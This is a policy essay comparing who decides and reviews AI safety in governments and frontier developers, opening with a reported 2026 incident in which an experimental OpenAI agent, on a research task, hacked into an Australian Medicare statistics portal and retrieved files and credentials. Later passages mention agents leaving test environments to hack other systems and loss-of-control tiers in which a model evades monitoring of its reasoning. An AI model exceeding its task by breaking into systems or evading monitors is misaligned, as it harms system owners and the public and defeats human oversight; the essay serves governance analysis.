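A real incident tested Australia's arrangements almost at once. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent used an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

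OpenAI said the model ran commands on the portal, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The company found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. It started reviewing earlier activity after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face became known in July, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's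 office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

OpenAI was clearly responsible for keeping its agent within its task and notifying the agency whose system it had entered, and Services Australia for securing the portal and reading its inbox. But nobody was clearly responsible for deciding what the government should do when a foreign developer reports that its model has broken into an official system.

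The existing AI posts did not fill that gap. Every department has a chief AI officer, according to Middleton, and Services Australia has an accountable official for AI, but that official oversees the agency's own use of AI. The email went instead to cybersecurity staff, who reasonably treated it as a vulnerability report, since OpenAI had described it as one.

The government's own inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found much the same problem. Agencies had well-designed and tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but these did not help them recognise or respond to this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy and regulation. The review recommends that the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator share information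 better. It also found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

The email was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed them, but later listed them among the things the model had retrieved. Staff who trusted the email would have had less reason to replace passwords quickly. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

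The delay occurred even though the Office of AI had existed for eight weeks when the email arrived. An office that designs standards will not learn of an incident promptly unless developers and agencies know to report it there. Federal coordination alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's agents had also retrieved internal technical information from systems of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, which answer to state governments.

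PM&C led the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. These bodies were therefore judging arrangements they were part of. They criticised the government's procedures, but an independent reviewer might have found it easier to say which agency should have acted sooner.

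On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He also announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, with power to enforce significant penalties. Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator could take clear responsibility for incident reports. It would also add to the many bodies already involved, so the government will have to decide whether a developer should first contact the regulator, the cyber coordinator or the agency whose system its model has entered.

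The review also recommends exchanging staff with frontier developers and encouraging them to set up research and training activities in Australia, which would give the government more influence over them. That may work, but ministers who want a company's investment may hesitate to penalise it. Someone will then have to choose between attracting investment and penalising the company, and only the prime minister can overrule all the ministers concerned.

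### Who approves a risk assessment inside a company

The same tests apply to a developer. Someone has to approve an assessment of a dangerous model, someone may be able to overrule that person, and others should hear of the decision in time to object. The Anthropic column below is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since moved to company-wide Risk Reports but still makes the decision itself.

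| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board, through its general authority over the chief executive | The board | Unclear |
| Who hears of it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before release | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Government authorities, in some cases of serious risk without adequate safeguards |

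Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who must make sure the company carries out its policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether Anthropic could release it. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Directors and trustees could therefore object before a release, but the policy did not require their consent.

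A second signature is a safeguard only if the second person is willing to refuse. Anthropic's policy did not explain what would happen if the chief executive and the scaling officer disagreed. The first two scaling officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than a junior safety manager could, but also has a large personal stake in the company's success. The trustees are more independent, but their main power is to choose directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That process is slow and would do little to stop a release planned for the following week.

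OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so it would be hard for a chief executive to ignore the group without staff finding out. Of the three companies, OpenAI is the most explicit about who can overrule whom. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, and the group cannot stop a release by itself.

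The board committee gained some independence in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms under which the committee belongs to the foundation and can halt even a release that OpenAI's thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board, but most of the foundation's other directors did at the time, so the two boards were still far from separate.

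A board may fail to overrule a chief executive even when it clearly has the power to. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it believed he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had an agreement to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had not been trying to block a particular model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of whether a board could stop a release. Still, directors who want to stop a profitable release now know that they may have to back down, and may lose their seats, if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

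It is harder to find out who decides at Google DeepMind, partly because the company belongs to Google, which builds the models into its own products. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve its response to a dangerous model. It gave two of its own councils and one at Google as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider could not tell whether all three had to agree or one was enough.

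It is still unclear who could veto a release that Google's product teams wanted. This does not show that Google's safety staff lack influence, because a company of its size may well have detailed internal rules that it does not publish. But without a named decision-maker, nobody outside the company can tell whom to hold responsible for a bad decision. The low scores that SaferAI gave companies for risk governance suggest that Google DeepMind is not the only one with this problem.

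Rules about who approves a release would have done little to prevent the Medicare breach. The model was never meant for release, and OpenAI found the incident only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. A committee could not approve each run, but it could approve the conditions under which agents run, such as whether they have access to the live internet, and assign someone to look for problems and report them. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

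### Command and independent checks

A chief executive can quickly settle a dispute that ministers might negotiate for months. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 without needing any other organisation's consent, and its leadership controlled the staff and the computers. Albanese had to coordinate the work of many ministers, seek the agreement of state leaders and prepare a bill that he did not expect to introduce to parliament until the following year.

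Many of the people who can delay a government decision can also criticise it without risking their jobs, which is a benefit of the slower process. An energy minister, for example, does not work for the industry minister. By contrast, OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's scaling officer may each have to contradict the chief executive of the company they work for. Boards and trustees are more independent, but they depend heavily on the company for information, and OpenAI's directors could not make their decision last in 2023.

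Members of parliament can also demand evidence from a government. At Senator Fatima Payman's request, the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age used them to reconstruct the government's response, in places to the minute. OpenAI has published no comparable record of what its staff discussed between 12 August and 10 September, when the company knew about the breach and the Australian government did not.

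## How laws and government testing connect safety frameworks to the state

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to tell governments about severe risks from their models. All three laws build on the companies' own safety frameworks. The US federal government instead relies on early access to models and on export controls.

### California's duty to comply

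The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Lawmakers observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. The law therefore requires every large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This makes following the company's own policy a legal duty, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

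The duty applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with such a model needs no framework, but it must publish basic facts about each release and report serious incidents. The penalty clause covers only the large companies.

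SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no threshold or minimum safeguard of its own. A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them.

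The law is more precise about what counts as a catastrophic risk than about how to address it. It defines one as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

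Information doesn't count if people can already find it in a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can argue that a textbook already contains what its model told a terrorist, but not that a rival's model would have given the same answer. This is stricter than the competitor clauses in several company frameworks.

SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation but does not define what counts as a single violation. If a framework promises a cybersecurity test before every release, and the company skips the test for a model that it then sells for 90 days, a court might count one violation for the missed test or 90 for the days on sale. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation and $90 million for 90. Only the attorney general can sue, so the question may stay open until the attorney general brings a case.

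On the narrow reading, the penalty of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers, and far less for the largest developers. A lawsuit might still damage a company's reputation with customers and investors.

The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in their frameworks. They can change the frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, which supported the bill, correctly argued in December 2025 that the law ensures companies can't abandon such commitments "quietly". They can still do so openly, as Anthropic did two months later with its promise to keep risk at acceptable levels.

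Another provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It applies equally to statements outside the framework, such as those in a blog post, a model's test report or a voluntary policy.

The state also receives information that the public does not. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

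SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The law was in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was killed or injured, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. The breach would therefore have counted only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's account does not describe such deception.

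Employees may therefore be a better source of early warnings than incident reports. They could notice breaches that outsiders would miss, such as a skipped test. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

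### New York's stricter first version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stronger. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required annual independent audits and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

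Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition and the audit and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

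Her objection had some merit, but the amended law relies on company frameworks that are no more specific about what level of risk is acceptable. The amendment moved that judgement from the state to the developer. Losing the audit matters more, because an auditor could have checked whether a company had done what it promised in its framework, even if nobody could say how much risk was too much.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies the definitions and ten subjects in California's law almost word for word. But it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. That could give New York a stronger case against a vague framework. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has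 happened. Unlike California's law, the amended act has no whistleblower protections.

To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. Registration isn't a licence, because the office does not have to approve the model. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, though the law sets no daily rate for breaking a framework.

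The new office can also write rules. It may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks or to supply more information after an incident, so New York could require more than California without passing another law.

### The EU's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. The European Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way of demonstrating compliance with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's 21 full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate compliance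 another way.

The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired its drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. Otherwise, a regulator with few technical staff would have to spend time on models well behind the frontier.

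The Code requires more of a framework than either state does. A signatory must divide risks into tiers, describe the safeguards for each tier, and justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far, which would give the EU's AI Office some warning. If an assessment finds a risk unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. The company still proposes its own criteria, as in California, but it has to justify them to a regulator.

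| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Revenue above which a framework is compulsory | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main demand on the framework | Describe the approach to ten subjects | Describe in detail the handling of the same ten | Justify which risks are acceptable, with tiers and safeguards |
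| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, which could plausibly change a decision about a release when a $1 million fine would not.

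The Commission's first major cases may clarify what the law covers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a dangerous product but not against an experimental model like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

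### One risk in two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their voluntary policies alongside the documents they wrote for these laws, so each company has two sets of rules for the same model. The difference between the two sets is clearest in OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks.

OpenAI's two documents describe the most dangerous kind of model in nearly identical words. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy, labels such a model Critical and requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

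In its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI labels the same model Tier 3 but does not explicitly require a halt. Its general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI may approve further development where the risk is acceptable. It does not commit to stopping development where the risk is unacceptable, although a reader might infer that it must stop.

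The strongest rule that applied to Astra in August 2026 was therefore voluntary. If OpenAI had continued training, critics could have accused it of breaking its commitment, but California's attorney general would have had a weaker case against it.

In other respects the legal document is stricter than the Preparedness Framework. It uses the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also has tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. At Tier 2, a model can reliably avoid detection even when OpenAI monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI regards most of these tiers as exploratory. The legal document also has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's competitor clause.

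It also creates new responsibilities inside the company. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk there. On paper, a second board can now see decisions that used to concern only the American board.

Anthropic's two documents overlap less. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic lists cyber, nuclear and radiological risks that are missing from its voluntary policy, as well as harmful manipulation, which has no threshold in that policy. The voluntary policy does have a threshold for automated AI research, but Anthropic does not name this as a separate risk in its summary of the compliance framework.

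It is debatable whether the voluntary policies fall outside the law. The California Legislature defines a frontier AI framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI states that the Preparedness Framework and its legal document together describe its practices, and the legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. A state lawyer could therefore argue that both are binding.

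OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has named which one. That seems the better reading, partly because companies' lawyers would probably remove ambitious promises from voluntary policies if every such promise could lead to a penalty. But it leaves some of the most demanding promises in the document that is hardest to enforce. The rule against false statements still allows some enforcement, since a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could face a penalty.

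### Federal access to models

The federal government has focused on the models themselves. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

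On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Lawfare's analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice.

This conclusion persuasively describes the pressure on companies. A developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's models has good reason to offer early access to its own, whatever the order calls it. But an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and usually a right of appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore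 face something like a licensing requirement without fully knowing the criteria for meeting it.

The state laws rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. Early access could correct this weakness, because government testers with 30 days and a working model could check a developer's claims directly. But nothing published links the tests to the developer's own thresholds. A company could therefore have to withdraw a model despite keeping every commitment in its framework, or break several commitments without the federal government objecting.

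Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three pending proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator able to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. In March 2026, however, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, Cooley reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

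### Whether frameworks are now part of national strategy

Governments use companies' safety frameworks, but this does not necessarily make the frameworks part of national AI strategy. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California officials receive risk summaries based on the companies' own assessments, and the EU's AI Office can compare several competitors' frameworks with access that no single developer has.

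National governments also depend on the models. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, report that US federal agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, including 445 high-impact ones. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI supply some of the systems. A government that relies on these companies needs to know how they test their models, and the companies' frameworks are among the few places where they explain this.

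The evidence on the other side is stronger. Two of the three laws come from US states and the third from the EU, so none is part of a national strategy. California was not carrying out a federal plan when it passed SB 53. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, justified the law partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", a remark quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

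Felt and Pan recommend federal standards partly to "reduce reliance on diverging state-level or industry-led frameworks", a recommendation that treats company frameworks as a stopgap. The main programmes in the Canadian, American and Chinese strategies do not depend on company frameworks. Faveri and Bhasin did not count how many national strategies mention these frameworks.

A government can rely on a document without making it part of its strategy. Tax officials depend on company accounts, but few people would call those accounts part of a country's economic plan. Safety frameworks would become part of a national strategy if the government used them to carry it out, for instance by buying AI models only from developers whose frameworks met a published standard. The United States already sets a condition on ideological bias for the models it buys, and it could set one on safety in the same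 way.

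## How often each document is reviewed and what triggers a review

Companies rewrite their safety frameworks, so a government that bought AI models only from developers with adequate frameworks would have to keep checking them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. National strategies change much less often, though many governments replace theirs well before the planned end date.

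Reviewing a document can mean revising its rules or aims, or reassessing what it covers, which is risk for a developer and progress for a government. Either can happen without the other. A developer may test ten models under the same policy, and a minister may report every year on an unchanged strategy. A scheduled date or an event, such as a security breach or an election, can trigger either kind of review.

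### Anthropic's record

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, in case better fine-tuning or tools had made an existing model more capable. Anthropic overran the three-month limit by three days in 2024 and reported that the extra time let its teams improve their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities.

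That October Anthropic doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, but kept the compute trigger. Its review of the first year found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic did not blame the deadline for them, though they are the kind of shortcut people take when they are short of time.

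Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its contents could be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Between reports, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research. That determination may come some time after its staff start using the model.

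Anthropic's policy has no fixed review date. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic promised regular updates in the first version, and it has made them.

| Version | Date | Days since the last version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | More flexible tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold and two separate levels for automated AI research |
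| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Less protection required against insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Automated research threshold revised again, and new rules for Risk Reports |

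Anthropic's policy has had nine versions, but several changed only a few sentences, so the count overstates how much the policy changed. Anthropic released version 3.1 after readers pointed out that the threshold for automated research did not clearly distinguish faster progress from more productive researchers. The correction took 37 days, and Anthropic had to revise the same threshold again three months later.

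A short amendment can also be important. Version 2.2 changed one footnote so that Anthropic's next security standard no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the model's refusals than from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it made the change to correct the standard or to make it easier to meet.

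Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer is supposed to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept the risk low.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the two laws

OpenAI promises to review its Preparedness Framework "at least once a year" and "potentially update" it. The second version came out in April 2025, 16 months after the first, so the next review was due by April 2026. OpenAI may well have carried it out, but the framework does not require it to announce a review, and a review that leaves the text unchanged still meets the commitment.

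OpenAI's framework sets no fixed schedule for testing. The company tests a model when it plans a deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not cover. This includes new frontier models, much more capable agents for internal use, smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly strong, and changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group has a fast track for emergencies.

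Astra triggered both kinds of review, at very different speeds. The reassessment took 25 days, from the first warning on 7 August 2026 to OpenAI's decision that the model was Critical. After the warning, OpenAI extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

Revising the document took much longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. That description understates the 2025 version's changes to the list of tracked risks and the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but its paper that day began with the break-in and Astra's test results, so events had clearly at least hastened the revision. Three months later, the contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2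 System Card* (2026) still listed tests for High and Critical levels in the same three tracked categories, so any rewrite had kept the basic scheme.

Google DeepMind has revised its framework more regularly, publishing versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, seven to nine months apart. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that the framework will keep evolving with new research, outside advice and lessons from using it. They give no date for the next version, but Google has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives it a deadline.

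| | Review of the framework | Reassessment of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | No fixed interval | Every three to six months, and for much more capable models |
| OpenAI's voluntary policy | At least once a year | For each deployment that might reach a new threshold |
| California's SB 53 | At least once a year | With each new frontier model, and normally every three months for internal use |
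| EU Code of Practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it | Every six months for a company's most capable models, or sooner if the case for accepting the risk has weakened |

California's law also requires a company to describe in advance the criteria that would lead it to update its framework, but lets the company choose them. The EU Code is stricter because the yearly assessment must cover both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it. Companies must send the AI Office any updated version within five business days.

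OpenAI's legal document lists more review triggers than its voluntary one. They include changes in the law, model capabilities, available safeguards and industry standards, as well as incidents at other companies. An assessment after another company's accident could be especially useful because a developer can learn from that failure before having one of its own.

The EU's six-month rule will probably matter less than it seems to. A company can skip the update if the model has not materially changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. Leading developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a new model with its own assessment will usually arrive before the six months are up. The rule matters most for models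 that a company keeps selling or using internally without replacing them.

### How long national strategies last

Governments mostly plan in periods of five or ten years. All five countries below have published at least one later strategy or its equivalent.

| Country | First strategy and planned horizon | Later strategies | Progress reporting | What the latest one followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
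| Canada | 2017, with five years of funding | 2022, with ten years of funding; 2026, with targets for 2031 and 2034 | Reports on the research programme from CIFAR, the institute that runs it | New prime minister and first AI minister |
| United States | February 2019, an executive order with no end date | October 2023, another order; July 2025, the AI Action Plan | No schedule in the 2025 plan | Change of president |
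| United Kingdom | September 2021, for ten years | January 2025, the AI Opportunities Action Plan | July 2022 and January 2026 | Change of government |
| China | July 2017, to 2030 | August 2025, the "AI Plus" plan | Milestones for 2020 and 2025 | Unclear; 2025 was a milestone year and the last before a new five-year plan |
| Singapore | November 2019, to 2030 | December 2023, for three to five years | Announcements in the annual budget | Spread of generative AI |

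Only Canada's 2022 revision clearly followed a schedule, because the first five years of funding were running out. The government published a new strategy about four years into the ten-year funding that followed.

It is often hard to tell what triggered a new strategy. Britain's ten-year AI strategy of 2021 lasted three years and four months, until the Labour government published its own plan. That was six months after Labour won the election of July 2024, but also two years after the release of ChatGPT. The election seems the likelier trigger, because the previous government had left the strategy in place after ChatGPT appeared. It had reassessed the risk and responded by founding an AI Safety Institute and holding an international summit.

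In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's order and three days later told officials to give him an action plan within 180 days. The White House published the plan on day 181. A new president can evidently get a strategy written quickly, but Trump also abandoned much of the earlier policy before anyone could have found out how well it was working.

Singapore is the clearest case of technical change prompting a new strategy. Its government explained the 2023 strategy partly by the rapid advance of generative AI, and the governing party had not changed. The government has also made changes between strategies, as when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council and a set of national AI missions in his February 2026 budget speech.

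China added to its strategy instead of replacing it. The 2017 plan runs to 2030 and allowed for adjustments as work progressed and technology changed. With AI Plus, the State Council set new aims for 2027 and 2030 but kept the 2017 plan's end date. Stable government makes this easier because no incoming party has a reason to discard its predecessor's plan, though it may also keep a poor plan in place for longer.

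In three of the five countries, the latest strategy followed a change of leader, and the timing of elections is unrelated to the pace of AI development. Five countries are too few to establish a general rule.

### How far a document falls behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it put the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a document is fully up to date when its author publishes it, the frontier will have moved this far by the next review:

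| Interval | Rise in the best score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | Anthropic's original testing interval |
| 6 months | 7 points | Longest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| 1 year | 14 points | Framework reviews under SB 53 |
| 4 years | 56 points | Roughly the time between Singapore's strategies |

A 56-point gap is about eleven times the five-point margin by which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra to set the record in November 2026.

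The calculation assumes that the pace is steady, that a point means the same at every level, and that no event triggers an early review. The steady pace is doubtful because those five points came 67 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, about twice the earlier rate, although one pair of releases can't establish a new trend. The index also measures general ability, not danger. And a 56-point gap doesn't show how outdated a four-year-old strategy is on schools or electricity, which change much more slowly than models.

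Shortening the review interval brings diminishing returns. Moving from a four-year cycle to a yearly one reduces the largest gap by 42 points, while moving from six months to three reduces it by only 3.5 points. Each additional review also takes staff away from other work.

A simple model can make the trade-off clearer. Let *r* be the yearly rise in the index, *T* the interval in years, *c* the cost of one review and *k* the yearly harm from each point by which a document lags. On average a document is *rT*/2 points behind, so the total yearly cost is:

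*c*/*T* + *krT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*kr*). If AI progress became four times as fast, the best interval would halve. If a review cost 64 times as much, the best interval would be eight times as long, such as four years instead of six months. A four-year cycle for a national strategy could therefore make as much sense as a six-month cycle for a developer, if revising the strategy cost about 64 times as much and delay did the same harm.

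Nobody has measured *c* or *k* for either kind of document. The harm may also rise faster than the lag, because a slightly outdated document may do no harm until a model crosses a threshold its author never considered. In that case, the best interval would be shorter than the formula suggests.

### Is faster review better?

The case for fast review is strongest when an outdated rule lets a dangerous model through or leaves staff without guidance on handling one. OpenAI's framework was almost 16 months old when the company first suspected that Astra was Critical. If the index kept to its trend, it had risen by roughly 18 points in that time. OpenAI still had no published standard for the safeguards a Critical model needed.

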